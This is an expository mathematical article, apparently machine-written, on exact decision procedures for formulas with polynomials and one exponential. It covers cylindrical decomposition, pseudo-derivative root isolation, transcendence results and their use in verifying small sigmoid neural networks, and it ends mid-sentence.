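# Exact decision procedures for restricted exponential-polynomial formulas, and their reach on small sigmoid networks

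## What the procedures decide and the mathematics they rest on

A decision procedure is an algorithm that determines, in finitely many steps, whether any given statement in a fixed class is true or false. In the first half of the twentieth century, Alfred Tarski found such a procedure for statements about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the order relation. He also asked whether one exists when the exponential function e^x is added. This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, is still open, but procedures exist for several restricted classes of statements with exponentials. These procedures matter for neural networks because the sigmoid, a standard function in these networks, contains an exponential.

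### From one sigmoid neuron to a formula

A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The sigmoid is the activation function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) = e^x/(1 + e^x). It rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at x = 0.

Suppose a neuron has one input x, weight 2 and bias −1, so that its output is y = σ(2x − 1), and an engineer wants a guarantee that y never exceeds 3/4 while x lies between 0 and 1. A verification query is the question of whether some input in that region violates the guarantee. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, define the query for a network N and a condition P that describes the violation. The query is satisfiable if there are real vectors x and y with N(x) = y and P(x, y), in which case x is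 a counterexample. Otherwise, the guarantee holds.

For the single neuron the query becomes this formula:

there are x, t and y such that 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, t = 2x − 1, (e^t + 1)·y = e^t and y > 3/4.

Isac and colleagues clear the fraction in y = σ(t) by rewriting it as (e^t + 1)·y = e^t. The two equations are equivalent because e^t + 1 is never zero. Substituting e^t/(e^t + 1) for y turns y > 3/4 into 4e^t > 3(e^t + 1), which simplifies to e^t > 3. As x runs from 0 to 1, t runs from −1 to 1, so the query is whether e^t − 3 is positive anywhere on that interval. It is not, because e^t is at most e, which is less than 3. The largest output is σ(1), about 0.731.

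An exponential polynomial in one variable is an expression P(t, e^t), where P is a polynomial with integer coefficients. For example, e^t − 3 is an exponential polynomial. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines networks with rational weights. These cause no difficulty, because multiplying a condition by a common denominator makes its coefficients integers.

Larger networks can be translated into formulas one neuron at a time. An example from Isac and colleagues has three inputs and the output 4σ(r(x₁ − x₂) − r(x₂ − x₃)), where r, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with 0. They ask whether inputs between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 1 and 2. The input (0, 1, 0) does, because the sigmoid's argument is then −1 and the output is 4/(1 + e), about 1.08. In the same paper, they prove that a procedure for all networks mixing sigmoids and ReLUs,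 with two further activation functions allowed, would also settle Tarski's question. Any unconditional method known today therefore has to restrict the problems it accepts.

### Tarski arithmetic and cylindrical decomposition

Tarski arithmetic consists of the first-order statements about the real numbers that use +, ×, 0, 1 and the order. "First-order" means that the quantifiers "there is" and "for all" range over numbers, not over sets or functions. Tarski's method, quantifier elimination, rewrites a formula as an equivalent one without quantifiers. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) gives an example from school algebra. The formula "a ≠ 0 and there is an x with ax² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to "a ≠ 0 and b² − 4ac ≥ 0", in which x no longer occurs. When quantifiers bind all the variables of a statement, elimination leaves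 only comparisons between integers, which simple arithmetic settles.

Tarski's algorithm was far too slow to use. The standard replacement is cylindrical decomposition, which George Collins published in 1974 and 1975, according to *Tarski's influence on computer science*. It divides space into finitely many cells so that every polynomial in the formula has a constant sign within each cell, and testing one sample point per cell is therefore enough. The cells are arranged in stacks, meaning that the projections of any two cells onto the space of the earlier variables are either identical or disjoint.

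*Enhanced CAD-Based Quantifier Elimination With Multiple Equational Constraints* (Davenport, England and McCallum, 2026) contains a small example that shows the algorithm from start to finish. The task is to eliminate y from the formula "there is a y with (x − 1)² + (y − 2)² = 0".

The first phase, projection, computes polynomials in x alone whose roots mark where the arrangement of real roots in y can change. For one polynomial, these are its leading coefficient in y, which is zero where a root goes to infinity, and its discriminant, which is zero where two roots merge. Two or more polynomials also need resultants, which are zero where two of the polynomials share a root. Here the leading coefficient is 1 and the discriminant is −4(x − 1)², whose only root is x = 1. The x-axis therefore splits into three cells: x < 1, x = 1 and x > 1.

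The second phase, lifting, builds a stack over each of them:

- Over x < 1, the sample point x = 0 gives 1 + (y − 2)², which has no real root. The stack is a single cell, and the polynomial is positive on it.
- Over x = 1 the polynomial is (y − 2)², with the root y = 2. The stack has three cells: y < 2, y = 2 and y > 2.
- Over x > 1, the sample point x = 2 again gives 1 + (y − 2)², and again there is one cell.

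Of the five cells, only the point (1, 2) satisfies the equation. It projects to x = 1 on the x-axis, so the quantifier-free answer is "x = 1". This answer depends on the order of the real line. Over the complex numbers, as Davenport and colleagues remark, the same elimination gives a condition that always holds, because a suitable complex y exists for every x.

This generality is expensive. For m polynomials in n variables, with degree at most d in each variable, Davenport and England (2016), in *Need Polynomial Systems be Doubly-exponential?*, give the dominant term of a bound on the number of cells for one widely used version of the algorithm:

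(2d)^(2^n − 1) · m^(2^n − 1) · 2^(2^(n−1) − 1).

"Doubly exponential" means that the number of variables appears in an exponent of an exponent. For two polynomials of degree 2, the expression equals 1,024 with two variables, about 17 million with three and about 4.5 × 10^15 with four. Actual decompositions can be much smaller. The example above has five cells, while the expression equals 128. The number of cells also depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm eliminates the variables. Shafiq and colleagues show a pair of polynomials in x and y for which one order produces 13 cells and the other 89.

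No elimination algorithm can avoid the worst case altogether, because of a construction that Davenport, in *On the Brown–Davenport construction*, traces to Joos Heintz. Start from a formula for y = f(x). With a few extra quantifiers, a single copy of that formula can express y = f(f(x)), so its length grows by only a constant amount. Repeating the step k times applies f 2^k times, and if f is a polynomial of degree d, the result has degree d^(2^k). A short formula with quantifiers can therefore describe an object that, without quantifiers, takes polynomials of very high degree, or very many polynomials, to describe.

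The construction needs "for all" as well as "there is", whereas verification queries use only "there is". *Lecture notes on complexity of quantifier elimination over the reals* (2021) gives the complexity of the algorithms in the form (kd)^E. For cylindrical decomposition, E grows exponentially with n, but for some methods that decide whether a system of polynomial conditions has a solution, E grows only in proportion to n. So a purely polynomial query is more tractable in theory than the doubly exponential figure suggests.

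### Why the exponential function breaks the method

The sigmoid's exponential takes a query outside Tarski arithmetic, as *Verisig* (2018), a work on control systems with neural network controllers, observes. Replacing e^t with a new variable u makes the query polynomial but loses the relation u = e^t, which polynomials cannot express. In the neuron example, the condition e^t > 3 would become u > 3, and the polynomial procedure would report the solution t = 0, u = 4, although e^0 = 1.

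A statement can be easy for a person to prove and still lie outside the class that Tarski's method accepts. Avigad and Friedman (2006), in *Combining Decision Procedures for the Reals*, give the example that 0 < x < y implies (1 + x²)/(2 + e^y) < (2 + y²)/(1 + e^x). This holds because all the terms are positive and the left side has the smaller numerator and the larger denominator. They stress that decision procedures for real arithmetic do not, in general, extend to new functions. For instance, adding sine and cosine makes the full theory undecidable.

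The more basic obstacle is determining the sign of a single number. Cylindrical decomposition must determine whether a polynomial is positive, negative or zero at each sample point. In Tarski arithmetic, the coordinates of sample points are algebraic numbers, meaning roots of nonzero polynomials with integer coefficients. An algorithm can store such a number exactly as a polynomial and an interval containing only that root of the polynomial. With exponentials, the boundaries between cells can be transcendental (not algebraic), such as ln 3, the root of e^t − 3.

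Numerical evaluation can determine the sign of any nonzero number, because computing more and more digits eventually separates it from zero. But if the number is zero, no finite number of digits rules out a tiny nonzero remainder. The procedures therefore also need a zero test, a method for deciding whether an exactly described number equals 0.

One way to test for zero is to find a gap around zero, as Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti explain in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*. If a value is known to be either 0 or larger than 1/t in absolute value, it is enough to compute an approximation with an error below 1/(2t). If the approximation is at most 1/(2t) in absolute value, the true value is 0. Otherwise, the true value has the same sign as the approximation.

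For any nonzero algebraic number, we can compute a minimum distance from zero, or gap. For example, take a + b√2, where a and b are integers and not both zero. Multiplying it by a − b√2 gives a² − 2b², a nonzero integer, so the product has absolute value at least 1. Since |a − b√2| is at most |a| + 2|b|, the absolute value of a + b√2 is at least 1/(|a| + 2|b|). For 1393 − 985√2, this gap is about 0.0003 and the value is about −0.00036, so four or five correct decimals are enough to determine the sign. For expressions with exponentials, finding such a gap, or some substitute for it, is a problem in number theory.

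### What number theory supplies

The Hermite–Lindemann theorem states that if a is a nonzero algebraic number, then e^a is transcendental. It implies, for example, that e^√2 does not equal 4.11325 or any other rational number, even though it agrees with 4.11325 to five decimals.

The theorem also yields a complete zero test for P(a, e^a) when a is algebraic and not zero. Grouping the terms of P by powers of e^a gives coefficients that are algebraic numbers, and an algorithm can test exactly whether each is zero. If all of them are zero, the value is 0. If any coefficient is nonzero, the value cannot be 0, because e^a would then be a root of a nonzero polynomial with algebraic coefficients, which would make it algebraic. Numerical evaluation will eventually determine the sign of a nonzero value. When a = 0, e^a is 1, so the test needs only integer arithmetic.

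The theorem soon stops applying when exponentials are nested. It implies that e is transcendental, but it doesn't cover e^e, because the exponent e is not algebraic. Stacked sigmoids have the same problem, because σ(1) = e/(1 + e) is transcendental and computing σ(σ(1)) requires taking its exponential.

Schanuel's conjecture would cover these cases. It states that if the complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) are algebraically independent. Linear independence over the rationals means that no sum q₁z₁ + … + qₙzₙ with rational coefficients equals 0 unless all the coefficients are 0. Numbers are algebraically independent if no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients equals 0 at them. For n = 1 and z₁ algebraic, the conjecture is the Hermite–Lindemann theorem.

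For example, take z₁ = 1 and z₂ = e, which are linearly independent over the rationals because e is irrational. The four numbers in the conjecture are 1, e, e and e^e, and two of them must be algebraically independent. The only possible pair is e and e^e, so the conjecture implies that e^e is transcendental, which nobody has proved without it. Applied to 1 and σ(1), the conjecture implies in the same way that σ(σ(1)) is transcendental.

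Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the full theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. As Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti recount, Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure needs a computable gap around zero for the values of exponential polynomials at certain solutions of equation systems; a theorem of Khovanskii guarantees that the gap exists, and the conjecture provides a way to compute it.

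### Three kinds of guarantee

An unconditional procedure stops with the right answer on every formula in its class, and the proof uses only established mathematics. The Achatz–McCallum–Weispfenning procedure for one exponentiated variable is an example. A conditional procedure does the same if Schanuel's conjecture holds. Usually the conjecture is needed only to ensure that a zero test stops, so a counterexample could make the program run forever but would not make it return a wrong answer. Root isolation for functions built from exp and log is an example of this.

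An incomplete procedure, such as the theorem prover MetiTarski, produces only correct proofs, but its search may end without one even when the statement is true. In Isac and colleagues' terms for verification, it is sound (its answers are correct) but not complete (it does not settle every query).

### A test inequality

One inequality about the sigmoid is small enough to try on several of these procedures and still awkward enough to tell them apart:

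σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/4 for all x ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is the tangent to the sigmoid at 0, where σ has the value 1/2 and the slope 1/4. Write σ(x) as e^x/(1 + e^x) and multiply both sides by 4(1 + e^x), which is positive. The left side becomes 4e^x and the right side (2 + x)(1 + e^x). Expanding and collecting terms gives the equivalent inequality

f(x) = (x − 2)e^x + x + 2 ≥ 0 for all x ≥ 0.

Calculus proves that f(x) ≥ 0 for all x ≥ 0. The second derivative of f is x·e^x, which is never negative on this range. Both f and its first derivative, (x − 1)e^x + 1, equal 0 at x = 0, so neither can fall below 0 as x increases.

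The example is awkward because f(0) = 0. Near 0 the function behaves like x³/6, so at x = 0.001 it is smaller than 2 × 10^(−10). A program might bound f on an interval by bounding each part of the expression separately. On [0, 0.01] it would find that f lies between about −0.0201 and 0.02, which doesn't determine the sign of f. Cutting the interval into smaller pieces helps everywhere except at the left end, because the lower bound on [0, h] is 2 − 2e^h, which is negative for every positive h.

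Allowing a small error does not help either. *Verisig* points out that reachability for sigmoid networks becomes decidable when the answer may be off by a tolerance δ. Here a violation is an x ≥ 0 with f(x) < 0. But x = 0 satisfies the relaxed condition f(x) < δ for every positive δ, so a "yes" to the relaxed query does not settle whether the original has a solution.

An exact argument does better here. If f(a) = 0 for a nonzero algebraic number a, the zero test from the Hermite–Lindemann theorem requires both coefficients, a − 2 and a + 2, to be zero, which is impossible. So 0 is the only algebraic root of f. Any other root would be transcendental, and ruling those out takes an argument about the whole curve, like the derivative argument above. A decision procedure has to find such an argument without human help.

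## The Achatz–McCallum–Weispfenning procedure for one exponentiated variable

Two derivatives were enough to prove the test inequality by hand. Achatz, McCallum and Weispfenning (2008), in *Deciding polynomial-exponential problems*, published an unconditional decision procedure that finds arguments of this kind automatically. It handles sentences with one exponentiated variable and any number of ordinary ones. According to Chen and Ge (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, the method uses a modified form of differentiation, Rolle's theorem and the Hermite–Lindemann theorem.

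### The accepted sentences

The input is a prenex sentence, meaning that all its quantifiers stand at the front:

Q₁x Q₂z₂ … Qₙzₙ ψ(x, e^x, z₂, …, zₙ).

Each Q is "there is" or "for all". The part ψ has no quantifiers and combines equations and inequalities between integer polynomials using "and", "or" and "not". Only x, the outermost variable, may occur in an exponential.

Simple rewriting brings many other sentences into this form. A power such as e^(3x) is (e^x)³, and multiplying through by e^x removes e^(−x). Substituting x = 6s turns e^(x/2) and e^(x/3) into powers of e^s. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind can swap places, so in a sentence that uses only "there is", any variable can become the outermost one. If the exponent combines several variables, as in e^(2z₂ − z₃), we can replace it with a new outermost variable x and add the condition x = 2z₂ − z₃.

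The class excludes sentences with e^x and e^z for two independent variables, with both e^x and e^(√2·x), or with e^(e^x). It also excludes the true and easily proved sentence "for every z > 0 there is an x with e^x = z", because x is the inner variable and the two different quantifiers cannot change places. The exponentiated variable must be outermost because eliminating an inner one can leave a relation that no combination of polynomial conditions expresses. For example, eliminating x from "there is an x with e^x = z and x = w" gives w = ln z.

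### Removing the inner quantifiers

The procedure first replaces e^x with a new variable y throughout the sentence. Everything after the quantifier on x is then a formula of Tarski arithmetic in which x and y are free, so ordinary quantifier elimination can remove z₂, …, zₙ and produce an equivalent quantifier-free formula φ(x, y). The equivalence holds for all real x and y, including when y = e^x, so the procedure can put e^x back. This leaves a sentence about a single variable, Q₁x φ(x, e^x). If Q₁ is "for all", the procedure looks for an x that makes φ(x, e^x) false.

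The query about the single neuron with weight 2 and bias −1 shows this step. With the exponentiated variable t outermost and z for the output, it reads:

there are t, x and z such that 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, t = 2x − 1, (e^t + 1)·z = e^t and z > 3/4.

Replacing e^t with y and eliminating x gives −1 ≤ t ≤ 1. Eliminating z gives (y − 3)(y + 1) > 0, so y > 3 or y < −1. The elimination allows y < −1 because it treats y as an arbitrary real number, but y stands for e^t, which is never negative. It remains to decide whether e^t > 3 somewhere on [−1, 1], as in the earlier calculation by hand.

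This step can take a lot of computation because it requires quantifier elimination for polynomials, with e^x counted as an additional variable. In *Deciding polynomial-transcendental problems*, McCallum and Weispfenning (2006) describe their approach as close in spirit to cylindrical algebraic decomposition and call it "cylindrical analytic decomposition".

### Pseudo-derivatives

The formula φ(x, e^x) contains finitely many exponential polynomials P(x, e^x), and its truth value can change only at their roots, so the second step is to isolate those roots.

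By Rolle's theorem, the derivative of a differentiable function has a root between any two roots of the function, so the function has at most one root between neighbouring roots of its derivative. For an ordinary polynomial, this gives a recursive algorithm, because repeated differentiation lowers the degree until only a constant remains. For exponential polynomials, repeated differentiation may never reach a constant, since the derivative of e^x is e^x.

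Dividing out powers of e^x at the right moments solves this problem. Write P as a polynomial in y whose coefficients are polynomials in x:

P(x, y) = a₀(x) + a₁(x)·y + … + aₘ(x)·y^m.

Assume that a₀ and aₘ are not the zero polynomial. If a₀ were zero, dividing P by y would lose no roots, because e^x is never 0. By the chain rule, which *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* (2019) gives in a more general form, the derivative of P(x, e^x) is DP(x, e^x), where

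DP = ∂P/∂x + y·∂P/∂y.

In DP, the coefficient of y^i is aᵢ′ + i·aᵢ. For i ≥ 1, this coefficient has the same degree as aᵢ. For i = 0, it is a₀′, which is zero if a₀ is constant and otherwise has degree one lower than a₀.

For the exponential function, the pseudo-degree of P can therefore be the pair (m, deg a₀), with pairs compared by first entry and ties broken by the second. The pseudo-derivative P* is DP divided by the highest power of y that divides DP. P* has the same real roots as the true derivative.

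Each step lowers the pseudo-degree. If a₀ is not constant, m stays the same and deg a₀ falls by one. If a₀ is constant, it vanishes from DP, the procedure divides by y, and m falls. This may raise deg a₀, but m can fall only finitely often, and so can deg a₀ between two falls of m. The chain of pseudo-derivatives therefore always reaches a nonzero constant.

The length of the chain also limits the number of roots. Each nonzero coefficient aᵢ takes deg aᵢ + 1 steps to disappear, except that the chain stops one step before the last of them does. Each pseudo-differentiation reduces the number of real roots by at most one, so P(x, e^x) has at most

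Σ (deg aᵢ + 1) − 1

real roots, counted with multiplicity, where the sum runs over the nonzero coefficients.

### Why no conjecture is needed

By Rolle's theorem, P(x, e^x) has at most one root between two neighbouring roots b and c of its pseudo-derivative. To find out whether it has one, an algorithm needs the signs of P(b, e^b) and P(c, e^c). Since b and c are usually transcendental, the algorithm has only intervals that contain them, and shrinking the intervals cannot confirm that P is zero at b or c.

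Let P and Q be coprime integer polynomials in x and y, meaning that they have no common factor involving x or y. This difficulty then disappears, because if P(a, e^a) = Q(a, e^a) = 0 for a real number a, then a = 0.

Since P and Q are coprime, their resultant with respect to y is a nonzero polynomial R(x), and R = UP + VQ for some polynomials U and V. Setting x = a and y = e^a makes the right side 0, so R(a) = 0 and a is algebraic. Exchanging the roles of x and y gives a nonzero polynomial S(y) with S(e^a) = 0, so e^a is algebraic too. By the Hermite–Lindemann theorem, a and e^a are both algebraic only if a = 0.

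Two coprime exponential polynomials can therefore both vanish only at 0, where e^x equals 1 and integer arithmetic gives their values exactly. At any other root of one, the other is nonzero, so computing its value numerically with increasing precision will eventually determine its sign.

The same statement implies that if P is irreducible, meaning it has no proper factors, then P(x, e^x) has no multiple root except possibly at 0. DP has no higher degree than P in either variable, so P can divide DP only if DP = cP for some constant c. In that case P(x, e^x) is a constant multiple of e^(cx), which has no roots. Otherwise P and DP are coprime, and their only possible common root is 0.

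Chen and Ge prove corresponding statements for several exponentials e^(v₁x), …, e^(vₙx), where the vᵢ are algebraic and linearly independent over the rationals, but they assume Schanuel's conjecture. The case of two exponentials shows why. Suppose that two coprime polynomials in x, e^x and e^(√2·x) both vanish at some a ≠ 0. Two equations in three unknowns leave one degree of freedom, so no two of the numbers a, e^a and e^(√2·a) are algebraically independent. This contradicts Schanuel's conjecture, which implies that two of them are. The Hermite–Lindemann theorem guarantees only that at least one of them is transcendental, which is not enough for a contradiction. With a single exponential, the two equations would force both a and e^a to be algebraic, which the Hermite–Lindemann theorem rules out.

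### The isolation algorithm

The algorithm first removes repeated factors from P, which leaves the set of roots unchanged. After that, P and its pseudo-derivative P* are coprime. It then works as follows:

1. Isolate the real roots of P* by calling the same algorithm. This recursion ends because the pseudo-degree of P* is smaller, and removing repeated factors cannot raise it.
2. Find the sign of P(x, e^x) at each of these roots. Integer arithmetic gives P(0, 1) if 0 is one of them. At all the others the value is not zero, so the algorithm computes with more and more digits until the sign is clear.
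3. Find the signs at the far ends of the line. For large positive x, the term aₘ(x)·e^(mx) dominates. For large negative x, the exponentials vanish and a₀(x) dominates.
4. Compare neighbouring signs. Opposite signs mean exactly one root in between and equal signs mean none. If the value at 0 is zero, then 0 itself is a root and there is no other root in the two adjacent intervals. Repeated halving narrows each interval as far as necessary.

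Consider the sentence "there are an x > 0 and a z with z² − 2xz + e^x = 0". The quadratic in z has a real solution when 4x² − 4e^x ≥ 0, so the sentence becomes "there is an x > 0 with e^x ≤ x²". The algorithm has to isolate the roots of e^x − x², and the chain is:

| Polynomial | Pseudo-degree | Real roots with y = e^x |
|---|---|---|
| y − x² | (1, 2) | one, near −0.70 |
| y − 2x | (1, 1) | none |
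| y − 2 | (1, 0) | ln 2, near 0.69 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | none |

The algorithm fills in the last column from the bottom. The function e^x − 2 increases from negative to positive, so it has one root, ln 2, which lies between 0.69 and 0.70. The function e^x − 2x falls before ln 2 and rises after it, so its minimum is there. For x between 0.69 and 0.70, e^x lies between 1.99 and 2.02 and 2x between 1.38 and 1.40, so the minimum is at least 0.59 and e^x − 2x has no root. Therefore e^x − x² increases everywhere. It is negative at −1 and positive at 0, so its only root lies between them.

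For x > 0, e^x − x² therefore keeps one sign, and one sample point is enough. At x = 1, the inequality e^x ≤ x² becomes e ≤ 1, which fails, so the sentence is false. Without the condition x > 0 it would be true, because x = −1 gives e^(−1) ≤ 1.

When φ contains several exponential polynomials, the procedure splits them into irreducible factors and isolates the roots of each factor separately. Two different factors are coprime, so they share no root except possibly 0, and the procedure can narrow the intervals around different roots until they are disjoint. For example, the roots of e^x − 3 and 5000x − 5493 are ln 3 and 1.0986, which differ by only about 0.000012. Because the factors are coprime, these nonzero roots must be different, so narrowing their intervals will eventually separate them.

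Once the roots are in order, the procedure tests φ at each root and at one rational number in each gap between them. At a root, one factor is zero, and the procedure can compute the signs of all the others. At a nonzero rational q, it uses the Hermite–Lindemann theorem to test whether P(q, e^q) is zero. These finitely many tests decide the sentence.

### The test inequality

For the test inequality, the procedure has to decide whether there is an x ≥ 0 with f(x) < 0, where f(x) = (x − 2)e^x + x + 2. As a polynomial in x and y, f is (x − 2)y + x + 2, with pseudo-degree (1, 1). Its pseudo-derivatives are:

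- (x − 1)y + 1, with pseudo-degree (1, 0);
- x, with pseudo-degree (0, 1), because the derivative is xy and the procedure divides by y;
- 1, with pseudo-degree (0, 0).

The procedure now works backwards through the chain. The member x has the single root 0, so f′(x) = (x − 1)e^x + 1 decreases up to 0 and increases afterwards. Integer arithmetic gives f′(0) = −1 + 1 = 0, so f′ is positive everywhere except at 0, and f is strictly increasing. Integer arithmetic also gives f(0) = −2 + 2 = 0, so 0 is the only root of f. It has multiplicity 3, because f and the next two members of the chain vanish there and the last one does not.

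The polynomials in the query are x and f, and their only root is 0, so the sample points in the region x ≥ 0 are 0 and, for example, 1. Since f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 3 − e ≈ 0.28, neither point satisfies f(x) < 0, which proves the inequality.

The bound on the number of roots gives a second proof. Both coefficients of f have degree 1, so f has at most (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) − 1 = 3 real roots, counted with multiplicity. The root at 0 has multiplicity 3, so f has no other real roots.

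The example also shows that the coprimality argument needs its exception for 0. The polynomials f and f′ are coprime, and yet both vanish at 0. A direct calculation of a combination in which y cancels gives

(x − 2)·f′(x) − (x − 1)·f(x) = −x²,

so 0 is the only place where both can vanish. The boundary point that defeats interval methods is the easiest one on the line for the symbolic method, because e^0 is an integer.

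### The REDLOG implementation and its cost

Achatz and colleagues implemented the procedure in REDLOG, a computer logic system. *Deciding polynomial-transcendental problems* (McCallum and Weispfenning, 2012) presents a later version of the method that covers more functions, but the implementation handles only the exponential function.

The procedure has been implemented, but Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti stated in 2025 that it had no known complexity bound. According to *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions*, such a bound is difficult to obtain because the procedure isolates roots by repeated halving.

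The correctness proof uses the Hermite–Lindemann theorem, which guarantees that P(b, e^b) is not zero but gives no lower bound on its distance from zero. The number of digits the algorithm needs depends on that distance. About five decimals are enough to distinguish ln 3 from 1.0986, but there are fractions that agree with ln 3 to any number of decimals. Bounding the running time therefore requires either a number-theoretic lower bound on the distance or a different way of counting roots, such as the Sturm sequences that the same 2019 work uses for formulas with one variable.

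### Logarithm, arctangent and other functions

The proof of the coprimality statement uses only one property of the exponential function, namely that a and e^a are never both algebraic unless a = 0. Anai and Weispfenning (2001), in *Deciding Linear-Trigonometric Problems*, call a function strongly transcendental with exceptional point p if z and f(z) are never both algebraic for z ≠ p. The exponential function has this property with exceptional point 0, so the natural logarithm has it with exceptional point 1.

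They derive the property for other functions from the complex version of the same theorem. Suppose that x and cos x are both algebraic. Then sin x is algebraic because cos²x + sin²x = 1, so e^(ix) = cos x + i·sin x is algebraic too. By the theorem, x must be 0. Sine, tangent and arctangent also have the exceptional point 0.

For any such function, two coprime polynomials in x and trans(x) can both be zero only at the exceptional point. McCallum and Weispfenning use this to extend the procedure to sentences with ln x or arctan x in place of e^x.

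The pseudo-derivative must also change, because the derivative of ln x is 1/x and that of arctan x is 1/(x² + 1). As Chen and Ge explain, the procedure works with polynomials in trans(x) whose coefficients may have powers of one fixed polynomial as denominators. The natural choice for ln x is x, which is positive wherever the logarithm exists, and for arctan x it is x² + 1, which is never zero. Differentiating a polynomial in ln x turns the leading coefficient aₘ into aₘ′, so the leading coefficient, rather than a₀, loses a degree at each step. Multiplying by a power of x beforehand clears the denominator of aₘ without changing any roots.

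The inequality ln x ≤ x − 1 for x > 0 has a short proof of this kind. The derivative of x − 1 − ln x is 1 − 1/x, and multiplying by x gives x − 1, whose only root is 1. Therefore x − 1 − ln x decreases until x = 1 and increases afterwards. Its value at 1 is 0, which the procedure can confirm exactly because 1 is the exceptional point of the logarithm.

McCallum and Weispfenning also show how to transform sentences with other functions, including hyperbolic functions, Gaussian functions and trigonometric functions on a bounded interval. Standard identities indicate how this can work. The hyperbolic cosine, (e^x + e^(−x))/2, is already an expression in e^x. For the Gaussian e^(−x²), adding a new outermost variable t with the condition t = −x² leaves e^t as the only exponential. For sin x with x between −π and π, setting t = tan(x/2) gives sin x = 2t/(1 + t²) and x = 2·arctan t, so arctan t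 is the only transcendental term left.

The bounded interval matters because sine has infinitely many roots on the whole line, so an algorithm cannot list them all. Chen and Xia (2024), in *Reduction of Transcendental Decision Problems over the Reals*, reduce the problem on the whole line to a bounded interval for some formulas in one variable. These formulas are quantifier-free and built from polynomials in sin x and cos x, with coefficients from a class of functions that is closed under differentiation and whose members have finitely many roots that an algorithm can locate. For each formula, there are computable numbers N and M such that the formula holds for all real x exactly when it holds for all x in [N, M]. With ordinary polynomials as coefficients, this gives an unconditional decision procedure.

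### The linear forerunners

The procedure's overall plan comes from earlier work on linear problems, in which variables may be added and multiplied by constants but not by each other. *Deciding Linear-Transcendental Problems* (Weispfenning, 2000) covers formulas whose inner variables occur only linearly, while an outer group of variables may also occur inside a transcendental function. The admissible functions include the exponential of a polynomial, hyperbolic functions and their inverses, and arctangent, and the variables may be real or integer. When an existential sentence is true, Weispfenning's procedure also gives a solution. Weispfenning suggests applying it to reachability in systems of linear differential equations.

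Anai and Weispfenning treat sentences with one trigonometric function, using the same two steps as the later procedure. They replace the trigonometric term with a new variable, remove the inner quantifiers by linear elimination, and put the term back. The result is a combination of conditions comparing cos x with lines cx + d.

The procedure uses the shape of the cosine curve to decide the formula. A sloping line y = cx + d can meet the curve only where cx + d lies between −1 and 1, which is a bounded interval. Between two neighbouring zeros of the cosine, a line meets the curve at most twice. The formula's truth value can change only at these meeting points and where a line crosses the x-axis, so it is enough to test a point to the left of them all, the points themselves, and a position immediately to the right of each.

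The points where a line meets the cosine curve are generally transcendental, so sorting them raises the same problem as sorting the roots of exponential polynomials. If two lines with algebraic coefficients cross at (α, β), then α and β are algebraic. The lines can meet the cosine curve at the same point only if cos α = β, which strong transcendence rules out for α ≠ 0. This is the coprimality argument for the simplest kind of polynomial. Anai and Weispfenning don't mention the exception when they state that cos α = β is impossible. The lines y = x/2 + 1 and y = x/3 + 1 meet on the curve at (0, 1), so an implementation has to check α = 0 separately.

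Their paper also notes that the sentence "there is an x with cos x = x" is true over the real numbers but false if x ranges only over the real algebraic numbers, because the solution is transcendental. The same holds for e^x = x², whose root near −0.70 is also transcendental.

Anai and Weispfenning did not prove a running-time bound, but they expected doubly exponential time for the general class and exponential time for sentences that use only "there is". The 2008 procedure accepts products of variables, which linear problems cannot contain, but it needs elimination for polynomials, which takes more computation. It uses a chain of pseudo-derivatives in place of the geometry of straight lines used before.

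### Formulas with free variables

Quantifier elimination, unlike a decision procedure, also accepts formulas with free variables. Given "there is a z with z² − 2xz + e^x = 0", in which x is free, it returns e^x ≤ x². This condition describes every x for which a solution z exists, whereas the decision procedure only determines whether there is such an x.

*Quantifier elimination for a class of exponential polynomial formulas* (2015) presents an elimination procedure for formulas in which the first variable may occur in an exponential. The procedure follows cylindrical decomposition, with a separate phase between projection and lifting that isolates roots in the first variable. A fourth phase constructs a quantifier-free formula from the cells where the original formula is true.

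The exponential enters when the procedure isolates roots. In the example, the boundary between cells on the x-axis is the root r of e^x − x² near −0.70. Lifting then requires finding the real roots of z² − 2rz + e^r, whose coefficients −2r and e^r are transcendental. The 2015 procedure describes the coordinates of such points by triangular systems, in which each equation introduces one more variable. Here the system could consist of e^x − x² = 0, with an interval that contains r, followed by z − x = 0, because the quadratic has the double root z = r.

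To recognize the double root, an algorithm must determine that the discriminant 4r² − 4e^r is exactly 0. By the coprimality argument, if P is irreducible and r is a nonzero root of P(x, e^x), then another polynomial Q satisfies Q(r, e^r) = 0 exactly when P divides Q, because otherwise P and Q are coprime and cannot both vanish at r. In the example, P = y − x² divides 4x² − 4y, so the discriminant is 0.

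The exponentiated variable must come first in the variable order, and cylindrical decomposition places free variables before quantified ones, so if any variable is free, the exponentiated one must be free too. For the single neuron, the procedure can find which values of t give an output above 3/4, namely those with e^t > 3. It cannot find which thresholds c the output can exceed when t lies between −1 and 1, because c is then free and t is quantified. The answer is c < σ(1), which polynomial conditions on c with integer coefficients cannot express, because their truth value changes only at algebraic numbers and σ(1) is transcendental. Anai and Weispfenning note a similar effect in the linear case. If the coefficients become parameters, their method still eliminates the quantifiers, but the result contains more complicated terms than the original formula.

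## Sturm sequences and running-time bounds for one exponential

The Achatz–McCallum–Weispfenning procedure has no known running-time bound and requires the signs of exponential polynomials at transcendental points. In *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions*, Barbagallo, Jeronimo and Sabia count roots by a method that requires signs only at algebraic points. Their algorithm decides whether some x in an interval satisfies a quantifier-free formula, and they prove bounds on its running time.

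The formula may contain x and one function φ whose derivative is a polynomial in x and φ itself:

φ′(x) = Φ(x, φ(x)),

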